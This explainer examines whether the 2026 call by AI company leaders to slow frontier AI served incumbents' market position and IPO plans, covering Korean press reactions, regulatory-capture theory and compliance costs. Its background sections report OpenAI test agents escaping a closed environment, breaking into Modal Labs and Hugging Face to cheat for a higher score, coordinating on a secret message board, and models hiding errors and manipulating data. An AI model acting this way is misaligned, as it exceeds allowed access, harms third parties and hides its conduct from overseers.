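# The 2026 call to slow AI as incumbent advantage and IPO risk management: the critique and the replies

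## The September 2026 call to slow AI, and who made it

On Saturday 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American artificial intelligence company Anthropic, published an essay on his website, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI companies should improve their most capable models more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival OpenAI, agreed within hours, and so did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models. The essay and these statements of agreement make up the slowdown call. Critics soon pointed out that the companies behind the call also stood to gain from it, and the argument since then has been about how far this explains why they made it.

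### What the companies sell

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the use of AI models. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer adjusts by training the program on text and other data. Anthropic's models are called Claude, and OpenAI's power ChatGPT. Individuals mostly pay by subscription, while businesses tend to pay by the amount of text their software sends to and receives from the model. Both companies also offer their models as agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision.

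A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and it is expensive to develop. Training takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months in purpose-built data centres. Researchers also use computing time on experiments beforehand, many of which lead nowhere. Developers spend nearly all of this money before the model earns anything, and a competitor's better model can make theirs look dated within months, so the spending starts again. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, put the cost of this race in the billions and doubted that it made for the best sales pitch.

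### The summer before the essay

Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development on 4 June, the first frontier company to do so explicitly, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. At the same time, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code and warned that AI might be getting close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

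OpenAI then had an accident while testing its agents' skill at cyberattacks in a closed environment. The agents reached the open internet and broke into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents went to extreme lengths for a narrow testing goal, a higher score, and found ways to reach secret information that would let them cheat. Thousands of agents took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

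The main phase of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical account, reported in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and went to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the activity to its tests, according to an earlier report in Fortune (2026). OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its own model training.

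OpenAI later let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research work on its premises for six days to find out what had gone wrong. METR and Redwood Research are external evaluators, independent organisations that test a company's models and safety procedures. The visit was short and came after the incident, and the length and timing of such visits became one of the main subjects of Amodei's essay.

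On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from which Amodei later took his title. Stan (2026) gave the first count of signatures in the headline *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number passed 1,200 within a day or so. The petition asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

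Each company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, because it would lose ground to those that carried on. They might therefore keep racing even if all of them would prefer to go slower. For this reason, the signatories wanted a mechanism that would bind everyone at once, with some way to check that others were complying.

"Employees" is also a slightly misleading word for the signatories, who included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted the next day, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. By the end of July, the leaders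 of both companies had publicly supported being able to slow down.

OpenAI said in August that it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September all the same. Within days Pachocki wrote that no company had solved the problems of alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", a remark that Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) picked up. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend.)

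Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in the second week of September and published a series of posts accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. A second former Anthropic employee, Joe Benton, wrote on 11 September that he had left a safety team there "to hold AI companies accountable". He described safety researchers who feel that if their employers stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but if their employers go on, they may take part in enormous harm. Amodei's essay appeared the next day. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, thought the essay was not necessarily a direct reply to Coxon, though it came amid a surge of public and congressional anger that his resignation had helped set off.

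### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build the next generation. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second reason is the Hugging Face incident. The damage was small and nobody was hurt, but a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have done catastrophic harm. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He adds that similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

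He also explains why he had not said this earlier. People proposed pausing AI in 2023, but he thinks the idea made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show the failures that researchers need to study. He believes the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave companies even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

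The plan has three steps, and they differ a good deal in who has to act.

In the first step, each frontier company would give a team of external evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training processes that produce them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for others, and promised the evaluators desks in its offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei called on governments to require the same of the other frontier companies. This step would let outsiders confirm whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing so. Without that confirmation, companies have little reason to trust each other's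 promises. The step does not slow anything down by itself.

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". This step would slow AI, but antitrust law is an obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to hold back a product is the kind it is meant to prevent. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, which could include US waivers.

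In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the essay's levels of agreement from easiest to hardest. Governments might ban a few narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They might also agree to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, though this would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest to agree on. Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to only somewhat fast, and that the change could make everyone much safer. He cites as precedent the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

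The essay says that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that progress will still seem fast. Amodei wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and external evaluators to confirm that they have. He took a firmer position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

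In his September essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has long argued for regulation even when this led people to accuse it of regulatory capture (getting rules shaped to suit itself), so he knew the charge was coming. He also writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead in AI. A suspicious reader can take that as an admission that the leaders would stay in the lead. But it also follows from the petition's reasoning, since a company that fears losing ground will only agree to slow down if it can keep its place.

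Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, added further demands on X the same day. She wanted the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to adversarial nations such as China, and to pass a national law requiring tests of frontier models, with the power to block any that prove unsafe. The three steps describe companies and governments coordinating, whereas Heck asked for compulsory rules, one of them aimed at keeping a rival country behind. The two sets of proposals overlap somewhat, since Amodei, in his November summary, counts "holding the line on export controls" as part of the third step.

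### Who agreed, and to what

Altman's reply was the most concrete. He wrote on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces the post in full. Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea", and promised that OpenAI would do the same. This firm commitment covered the first step, which a company can take alone. He later welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards for advanced AI, but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety.

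Musk endorsed the call in three words, "Dario is right", without naming any particular measure. He then noted that he had been warning about AI for years, and repeated his view that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. Berkowitz points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's for data centre capacity, so the two are not simply rivals.

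Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had taken a public position before the essay. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote in a comment on the July petition that he was among the prominent leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. Amodei asked for more than that in September. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, also signed the petition.

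Objections arrived the same day. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for stopping open source and for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic. Five days later Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and observed that the company calling for a slower race was winning it and preparing its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Commentators in South Korea and elsewhere made two claims about the call. The first is that high safety standards make it more expensive for latecomers, the companies and countries still behind, to catch up, and so protect the incumbents leading the market. The second is that a public commitment to caution calms investors who worry that accidents, lawsuits or government orders will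 interrupt an AI company's business, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell them shares.

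## How Korean commentators read the call

South Korean news sites first reported the slowdown call as an agreement. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, Lee Seon-min (2026) reported on the news site Insight, in *AI 개발 너무 빠르다...* ("AI development is too fast"), that the heads of the leading AI companies had agreed to control the pace of development. This was an overstatement, since Altman had promised to let evaluators in, Musk had written three words, and nobody had agreed on a pace. By Monday afternoon, business reporters were writing about what the companies stood to gain.

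Many Korean readers also had money at stake. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which make memory chips for AI data centres, make up a large part of the Korean stock market. The country's main share index fell by more than 3% that Monday and both chipmakers' shares fell too, Oh Dong-hyun and Yoon Jung-min (2026) reported in *"이대론 인류멸종" VS "中 감속할까"* ("'Human extinction at this rate' vs 'Will China slow down?'"), an article for the news agency Newsis. They added that some analysts also blamed tension in the Middle East.

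Korean reporters often report opinions without naming a source, using phrases that translate roughly as "an analysis has emerged" or "some also voice suspicion". This can make it hard to tell whether an argument is the reporter's own, an analyst's, or industry talk. The critics they name in this debate are mostly American.

### The first suspicions

Lee Yoon-gu's (2026) *왜 하필 지금?* ("Why now, of all times?"), a news report of 14 September for the business site Newsway, begins with the leaders' safety argument. It then raises the suspicion, without attributing it to anyone in particular, that the proposal may serve to protect the companies already in front, since they may find it easier to keep their technical lead and market position if they all slow down at once.

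The argument depends on the leaders slowing down together, with or without a new law, and on what everyone behind them does in the meantime. If the followers carry on at full speed, the gap shrinks.

Minutes later, Newspim's subscription service for investors published Lee Hong-kyu's *감속론의 속내...규제 앞세운 개방형 옥죄기인가* (2026) ("The real intention of the slowdown argument: squeezing open models behind a front of regulation?"). Lee notes that the heads of three rival companies had never before agreed publicly, on the same day, to slow the improvement of their best models. Lee writes that the industry was looking at the conditions attached, because Amodei had presented voluntary restraint and a demand for government regulation as one package. This fairly describes most of the plan, but not the resident evaluators, whom Anthropic had already promised to let in.

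The headline's "open models" are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or adapt them. They compete directly with companies that charge for access to a model. Palihapitiya had made much the same complaint on the day the essay appeared.

Newspim had been running articles on this conflict since mid-August. On 19 August it asked in a headline whether warnings about the dangers of open models were a way of "kicking away the ladder" presented as national security. Two days later it asked what would happen to Anthropic's and OpenAI's IPO plans if open models closed the gap. Both parts of the Korean critique, the barrier to competitors and the stock market listing, were therefore in print about three weeks before Amodei published the proposal. Some critics already had their interpretation before they saw it, though the commercial pressures they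 pointed to also existed by then.

### Kicking away the ladder

The phrase "kicking away the ladder" (사다리 걷어차기) describes someone who climbs to the top and then removes the ladder so that nobody can follow. The German economist Friedrich List applied the image to Britain in 1841, saying it had grown rich behind tariffs and then recommended free trade to everyone else. Koreans know the phrase largely through the economist Ha-Joon Chang, whose book *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) made the same criticism of the advice rich countries give to poor ones.

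Given this history, the phrase is a charge of inconsistency as well as of building a barrier, since the leaders would now deny others the means they used to get to the top. Anthropic and OpenAI built their businesses without outside evaluators in their offices, and Amodei now wants governments to require such evaluators at every frontier company. A latecomer would become subject to the requirement just as it caught up.

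Oh Dong-hyun (2026) gives the fullest version of the charge in *그들만의 리그, 제2의 핵우산 전략?* ("A league of their own, a second nuclear umbrella strategy?"), a Newsis analysis of 19 September. Oh cites "some" critics who argue that leading companies able to raise tens of billions of dollars can pay for outside evaluation, safety testing and secure infrastructure, while the high cost is a huge barrier for latecomers. Oh attributes the ladder charge to the American investor Michael Burry, who called the companies' demand self-serving.

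Oh and the August headline in Newspim both use the image of a ladder, but they mean different things by it. Newspim meant open-weight models, which latecomers can build on without training their own from scratch, while Oh means the chance to develop a model without paying for expensive safety work. A rule could remove one ladder and leave the other. Compulsory evaluators would add to a developer's costs without stopping anyone from publishing a model, while a ban on publishing parameters could badly hurt open developers without costing closed ones anything.

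Jung Woo-ju, who runs the Korean AI company IndieJ, said people should test whether the warning is sound separately from whether the proposed rules would work. Jung also wanted someone to examine what gives those who hold the brake the right to hold it (quoted in Yoo Hyung-dong, 2026, *AI 브레이크, 누가 밟을 수 있나?* ["Who can step on the AI brake?"], published on the news site AIPost on 28 September). Testing the warning and the rules separately matters because the leaders could be right about the danger and still propose rules that do little except hamper their competitors.

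### What came from the *Wall Street Journal*

Two articles of 15 September drew on an analysis that the *Wall Street Journal* had published the day before. The earlier, *앞에선 AI속도조절 한목소리…뒤에선 'IPO·주도권' 복잡한 셈법* ("One voice on pacing AI in public, complicated sums about IPOs and control behind the scenes"), is by Kwon Young-jeon (2026), San Francisco correspondent of Yonhap, South Korea's main news agency. It relays the *Journal*'s diagnosis that a clash between money and safety had thrown the AI industry into crisis, and that scientific progress, moral duty and economic incentives had become entangled.

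Kwon next reports a much harsher criticism, that the companies champion safety while calculating how to raise their value before an IPO and keep competitors in check. Kwon does not say whose criticism this is. The words quoted from the *Journal* describe only companies caught in a dilemma, so a reader who runs the two passages together will credit the *Journal* with an accusation that is not in the quotation.

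*'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* ("US AI companies call for slower development, but their real calculations are complicated"; Jung Seung-pil, 2026) appeared on the news site iNews24 about four hours later. It discusses nearly the same topics as Kwon's article: the *Journal*, savings on training, the IPOs, barriers to new companies, and China. Both articles also quote David Sacks, a White House adviser who told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were altruistic. Because they overlap so much, the two articles provide little more evidence than one would. Jung is also less careful about attribution, stating as fact the argument about savings that Kwon credits to market analysts.

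On regulation, Kwon is the more specific of the two. Kwon worries about regulatory capture by the developers of closed models, among whom Kwon counts Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Meta. Rules written under their influence could keep out start-ups and stop open-source developers and Chinese companies from catching up. Meta fits badly in this list. Lee Byung-chul (2026) reports in *세계 최강 AI 기업이 주장하는 AI 감속론, 진정성 의문* ("Doubts about sincerity as the world's strongest AI companies argue for a slowdown") that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had recently joined Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, in telling President Trump of their concerns about a new AI regulator. Meta's own leaders also took different positions, since its chief scientist had signed the July petition.

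Jung Seung-pil ends by writing that DeepSeek and Alibaba were catching up quickly and that Trump had said China would be the only country to welcome a slowdown. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, because a slowdown that lets Chinese companies catch up does not protect the American leaders' position. A slowdown could do both if its rules shut Chinese models out of Western markets without slowing their development, but then the protection would come from the rules rather than the slower pace.

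### The stock market listings

Anthropic and OpenAI reached opposite conclusions about what safety meant for the timing of their IPOs. Anthropic, which had started the debate, still reportedly planned to complete its IPO before the end of the year. OpenAI wanted to wait until 2027 and gave safety as the reason. Kwon describes this with the Korean idiom "channelling water into one's own rice field", which means interpreting a situation to suit oneself.

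Jung Seung-pil adds that the *New York Times* had reported in June, before the argument about pace grew, that OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO because of its valuation. If so, OpenAI had a financial reason for the delay before it gave a safety reason. The safety reason may be sincere too. But the delay is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the IPO argument, which is that the companies called for caution in order to sell shares soon and at a good price.

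The critics also disagree about how the call would help AI companies. Kwon argues that companies that stop racing spend less on training while their existing models keep earning money, which makes the accounts they publish before a listing look better. Oh reports a different argument, that a company makes itself look rare and valuable by calling its technology so powerful that it has to go slowly. Some in the market already expected Anthropic to be worth as much as $2 trillion. Investors might also pay more because a public commitment to caution eases their fear that safety problems will interrupt the business.

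The companies would have to really slow down to make the savings, but the other two effects could come from the statement alone. The argument from rarity assumes that the danger impresses investors, and the argument from reassurance assumes they believe the company can control it. One statement could both impress and reassure investors, but it could also frighten them away. Even leaving the Middle East aside, the fall in Korean shares on 14 September does not show how the call affects investors in AI companies, because chipmakers lose sales when AI companies train less and the AI companies themselves may not.

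Oh also mentions a theory of particular interest to Koreans, that the American companies were joining forces against the rising price of memory chips. Buyers who threaten to buy fewer chips can bargain harder. Oh offers no evidence for this theory and then calls all the theories no more than suspicion.

### Writers who took the warning seriously

Oh held back on the grounds that AI systems really were escaping control. OpenAI had disclosed six cases in the previous six months in which its models behaved in unexpected or worrying ways, including getting round restrictions, manipulating data and hiding errors. Oh concluded that the safety problem was hard to dismiss as marketing.

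Oh's article also raises two doubts about the resident evaluators that are unrelated to latecomers. People with employee-like access might leak a company's core technology, and evaluators who depend on a company for money might not examine it properly. The second doubt is that the safety standard would be too weak, while the ladder charge depends on the standard being a heavy burden. Both can be true of the same rule, because an evaluation can cost more than a newcomer can afford and still be too lax to change anything at Anthropic.

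Lee Byung-chul, New York correspondent of the Korean business daily *Financial News*, wrote the 20 September feature whose headline doubted the leaders' sincerity. It reports the objection that safety is a pretext for holding competitors back, and that regulation could entrench the market power of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Lee calls the acceleration of AI research the core reason for Amodei's timing, which Newsway had questioned. Lee cites OpenAI's announcement on 10 September that its systems had reached the level of an automated "AI research intern", and says Anthropic's engineers were producing far more code with AI's help.

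That is also Amodei's own explanation, so it is hardly independent support. Still, the essay's timing fits an innocent account as well as a cynical one, because AI had begun to speed up its own development in the same months that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

Lee Byung-chul presents the opponents as latecomers chasing the leaders. That description fits Meta better than Nvidia, which sells AI developers their training chips and earns more when they all build quickly. Kim Yeon-jin (2026), in *AI 속도조절론 VS 가속론* ("Pacing versus acceleration"), an article of 1 October for the business newspaper Etoday, finds business interests in both camps. The article contrasts Huang's demand for speed with Altman's demand for safety, and describes AI safety itself as a huge new business opportunity. If having a commercial interest discredits Amodei's argument, it discredits Huang's equally.

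Ma Ju-young, a reporter at AIPost, accepted the warning outright. In an opinion column of 14 September, *AI 수장들의 자발적 '스톱'* (Ma, 2026) ("The AI chiefs' voluntary 'stop'"), Ma wrote that no signal is more frightening than an offer to brake from the people at the front of a technology. As in other industries, people who make money from a product have good reason to play down its dangers, so their warnings carry more weight. The cynical reading instead treats the speakers' position as market leaders as a reason to distrust them. Which inference is better depends largely on whether the leaders would lose or make money by slowing down.

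Oh and Yoon also treated the danger as real in their report of 14 September, citing the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Like the July petitioners, the experts they consulted doubted that any company could slow down alone. These experts wanted outside inspectors comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks what countries do with nuclear material.

### Korea as a latecomer

Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers, so who would bear the burden of a slowdown is a practical question there. Kim Dong-won (2026) canvassed Korean companies and academics for *AI 감속론에 복잡해진 한국 전략* ("The slowdown argument complicates Korea's strategy"), published by ZDNet Korea on 15 September. They did not want to slow research while China and others carried on, and preferred stronger safeguards when a product is released and used. Two days later, in *"200㎞ 달려도 도로에선 100㎞"* (Kim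 Dong-won, 2026) ("It can do 200 km/h, but on the road it does 100"), Kim compared this approach to a fast car that keeps to the speed limit.

Starting safeguards when a product goes on sale would let Korea keep catching up, but it would not address part of what worries Amodei. Such safeguards would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests.

The government took a similar view. On 1 October its National AI Strategy Committee held a seminar on the slowdown debate, which Park Jong-jin (2026) reported in *국가AI전략위 "AI 속도조절 없다"* ("National AI Strategy Committee: 'No slowing of AI'") for the technology newspaper ETNews. Korea had to catch up with the United States and China while competing with several other countries for third place, so the committee proposed to develop frontier models at home and to strengthen testing and control even faster.

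Kim Sung-hoon, head of the Korean AI developer Upstage, told the seminar that slowing down in Korea could make the gap with the global technology companies permanent and deepen the country's dependence on them. He proposed that Korea first master AI that improves itself, and only then consider pacing and safeguards in line with the rest of the world (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* ["Vice-chair Ha Jung-woo: 'Safe frontier AI capability is a necessity, not a choice'"], iNews24). But self-improving AI is what Amodei most wants to limit. If every latecomer followed Kim's advice, several more developers would have it before talks on a limit began. Upstage, which builds models, would also gain from the policy.

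Other speakers wanted more safety work as well as more development, according to Seo. Choi Dae-seon, a professor at Soongsil University, said that Korea's existing legal categories, which sort AI by its impact or by the computing power behind it, could not adequately address the risks of frontier models. Lee Han-wool of the security company AIM Intelligence said that Korea should be able to evaluate and control models independently while also cooperating internationally.

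Kim Sung-hoon argues that Korea would be stuck behind if it slowed down while others did not. His argument would hold even if Amodei's essay were entirely sincere. It is easy to confuse with the ladder charge, in which Korea is stuck behind because latecomers have to follow rules that the leaders helped write.

### The claims to test

The Korean coverage and the wider critique contain seven claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first six are about effects, and all of them could be true even if the seventh, which is about motive, is false.

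1. Compulsory evaluation, testing and security would take a larger share of a latecomer's budget than of an incumbent's, by enough to delay some latecomers or keep them out (Oh, Jung Seung-pil).
2. The rules that follow from the call would restrict open-weight and Chinese models more than the incumbents' closed ones (Lee Hong-kyu, Kwon).
3. If the leading companies slow down together, their lead in capability and market share will last longer than it would in an open race (Lee Yoon-gu).
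4. Slower development would cut the incumbents' costs by more than it cut their revenue, in time to improve the accounts that investors see before an IPO (Kwon).
5. Investors pay more for a company that describes its own technology as dangerously powerful (Oh).
6. Investors pay more for a company that commits itself publicly to caution, because they expect fewer interruptions to its business.
7. Anthropic and OpenAI made the call in order to obtain one or more of these gains, and without them would have stayed silent or proposed something else.

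## How safety rules can raise costs for latecomers

Part of the cost of obeying a safety rule is fixed, meaning it is the same whatever the size of the company. If a law requires AI developers to publish a plan for handling dangerous capabilities, each developer needs people to write the plan, test models against it and answer the regulator's questions. A company with a thousand customers needs nearly as many of these people as a company with a million.

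A large company spreads the fixed cost of complying with a safety rule over so many sales that it hardly affects the price of each one. A small company has to recover the same sum from far fewer customers, so it must charge more or earn less. Investors considering a new competitor can foresee the lower profit, and some will invest less, wait a few years or drop the idea. The incumbents then face fewer competitors, even though the rule treats every company alike. This is how the Korean critics' first claim is supposed to work.

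### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs every developer $50 million a year, and that lawmakers could exempt companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Share spent on compliance, no exemption | Share spent on compliance, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | 0% |
| Just over $500 million | 10% | 10% |
| $5 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

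The smallest company could hardly survive without the exemption, which spares it all compliance costs. The heaviest burden then falls on a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold. Suppose such a company keeps 20% of its revenue as profit before compliance costs. Its profit is about $100 million just below the threshold but $50 million just above it, and its revenue has to reach $750 million before its profit recovers. This gives the company a good reason to stay small or sell itself to an incumbent. Lawmakers could avoid this by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

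The example probably overstates the problem because it treats the whole cost as fixed. A company with more models and data centres has more to test and secure. If only $5 million of the cost were fixed and the rest grew in proportion to revenue, the largest company would still pay $50 million, but the smallest would pay about 5% of its revenue instead of 50%, even without an exemption.

### Regulatory capture and raising rivals' costs

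*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler's classic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will use it to keep newcomers out. A few companies may each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they pay for lobbyists, while millions of customers each lose so little that they hardly notice. Stigler tested the theory partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to compete with the railways. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances, since trucks were little threat to them there.

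Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can gain by raising its competitors' costs, even if its own costs rise too. This is often easier than driving competitors out with low prices, which requires losing money now in the hope of earning it back later. Competitors whose costs have risen cut their output immediately, and the company can then raise its prices or sell more. Salop and Scheffman mention mandatory product standards as something that could shut out rivals at almost no cost to a dominant company. Roughly, the strategy is profitable if the company can raise its price by more than its cost per unit rises.

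In the worked example, a company with $50 billion in revenue would recover its whole compliance cost if the rule let it charge 0.1% more without losing customers. Nobody outside the company would notice such a small increase. The fact that Anthropic and OpenAI would also have to pay for compliance therefore does not answer the critics.

But the higher price depends on weaker competition, and it isn't obvious which competitors the rule would weaken. Anthropic competes most directly with OpenAI and Google, which can bear the same cost just as easily, and an exempt start-up's costs don't rise. The incumbents would benefit mainly if the rule held back companies just above the exemption threshold, or well-funded ones that would otherwise have grown past it. Few companies fit either description, but with so few frontier developers, one more could change the market considerably.

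Capture can also produce rules that are too weak, if a company asks for a lax law to head off a stricter one.

### Whom the laws cover

Most laws on frontier models cover models whose training used more than a set amount of computing, measured in arithmetical operations (often called FLOPs). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the EU's threshold. California's threshold is ten times the EU's.

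| Law or proposal | Computing threshold | Money threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ | None |
| Korea, AI Basic Act, safety duties | At least 10²⁶, plus further criteria | None |
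| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | More than 10²⁵ | AI revenue over $500 million, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Any developer above the computing threshold, even one with revenue below $500 million, must also publish a report when it releases a frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

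None of these state laws looks expensive for an incumbent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) comparison of state bills and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that states had passed modest laws that mirrored existing industry practice, while the strictest bills had failed. This is close to Salop and Scheffman's case of a standard that costs the dominant company almost nothing. A latecomer above the thresholds would have to build from scratch the practices that Anthropic and OpenAI already had. But a law that requires little can't be much of a barrier.

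The European Union does not exempt companies with low revenue from its heaviest duties on general-purpose models. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report incidents. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that they should not apply to its model above it. The critics' argument is strongest here, because a small European company that trains one large model takes on the same kinds of duty as Google.

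Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. A developer whose model passes the computing threshold and meets the science ministry's other criteria must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for responding to accidents. Foreign companies above certain sizes, such as those with a million daily users in Korea, must also appoint a representative there. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which even a start-up could afford. Korean companies that train smaller models are exempt from these safety duties, so the charge that safety rules hold back latecomers is about rules that might come later, in Korea or in the markets where Korean companies want to sell.

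### What compliance costs next to training

The best-known cost estimates for the EU law cover AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check its own work, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that a business with revenue of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who had worked on the study, replied that Mueller had counted the cost of a new system for every company, although many already had one. These estimates are of little use for frontier models, but the question in dispute, how much of the cost was both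 fixed and new, matters for frontier developers as well.

Defenders of AI rules reply that any such cost is small beside the cost of training. How far this is true depends on the size of the training run. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. By a rough calculation, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million if the developer rents chips at $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million.

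The $50 million in the worked example is about a third of the cost of the larger run and more than three times the cost of the smaller one. But besides the final run, a developer also pays for experiments, salaries and the computers that serve its customers. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research and development, $50 million is 5% of that budget, which would be annoying but probably not enough to keep it out of the market.

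Anthropic's proposed thresholds follow the same reasoning. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested exempting developers below cutoffs of around $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. In June 2026, its *Advanced AI Framework* raised the revenue cutoff to $500 million, which would exempt more companies. When Anthropic explained how it would comply with SB 53, it also argued that rules should apply only to established developers of the most capable models, to avoid burdening start-ups.

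The framework's spending threshold exempts fewer new companies than it appears to. A company with rich backers but no product or revenue could still spend more than $1 billion a year on research, and it would be covered if it trained a model above 10²⁵ operations. There is a safety reason to cover it, since a model's danger doesn't depend on whether anyone pays for it. But such a company is also the kind of latecomer that could threaten Anthropic.

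Chen Yuli (2026) criticised Anthropic's plans on the Chinese business site Huxiu, in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* ("Behind a secret draft, the AI giants' ambition can no longer be hidden"). Chen argues that established companies can adapt to the rules most cheaply, while latecomers must pay an absurdly high price to enter the market. Yet Chen also calculates that only five companies meet the framework's thresholds today (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) and that most start-ups fall outside them. A start-up would therefore face these costs only after it had become very large.

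### Kaplan's figures and the computing thresholds

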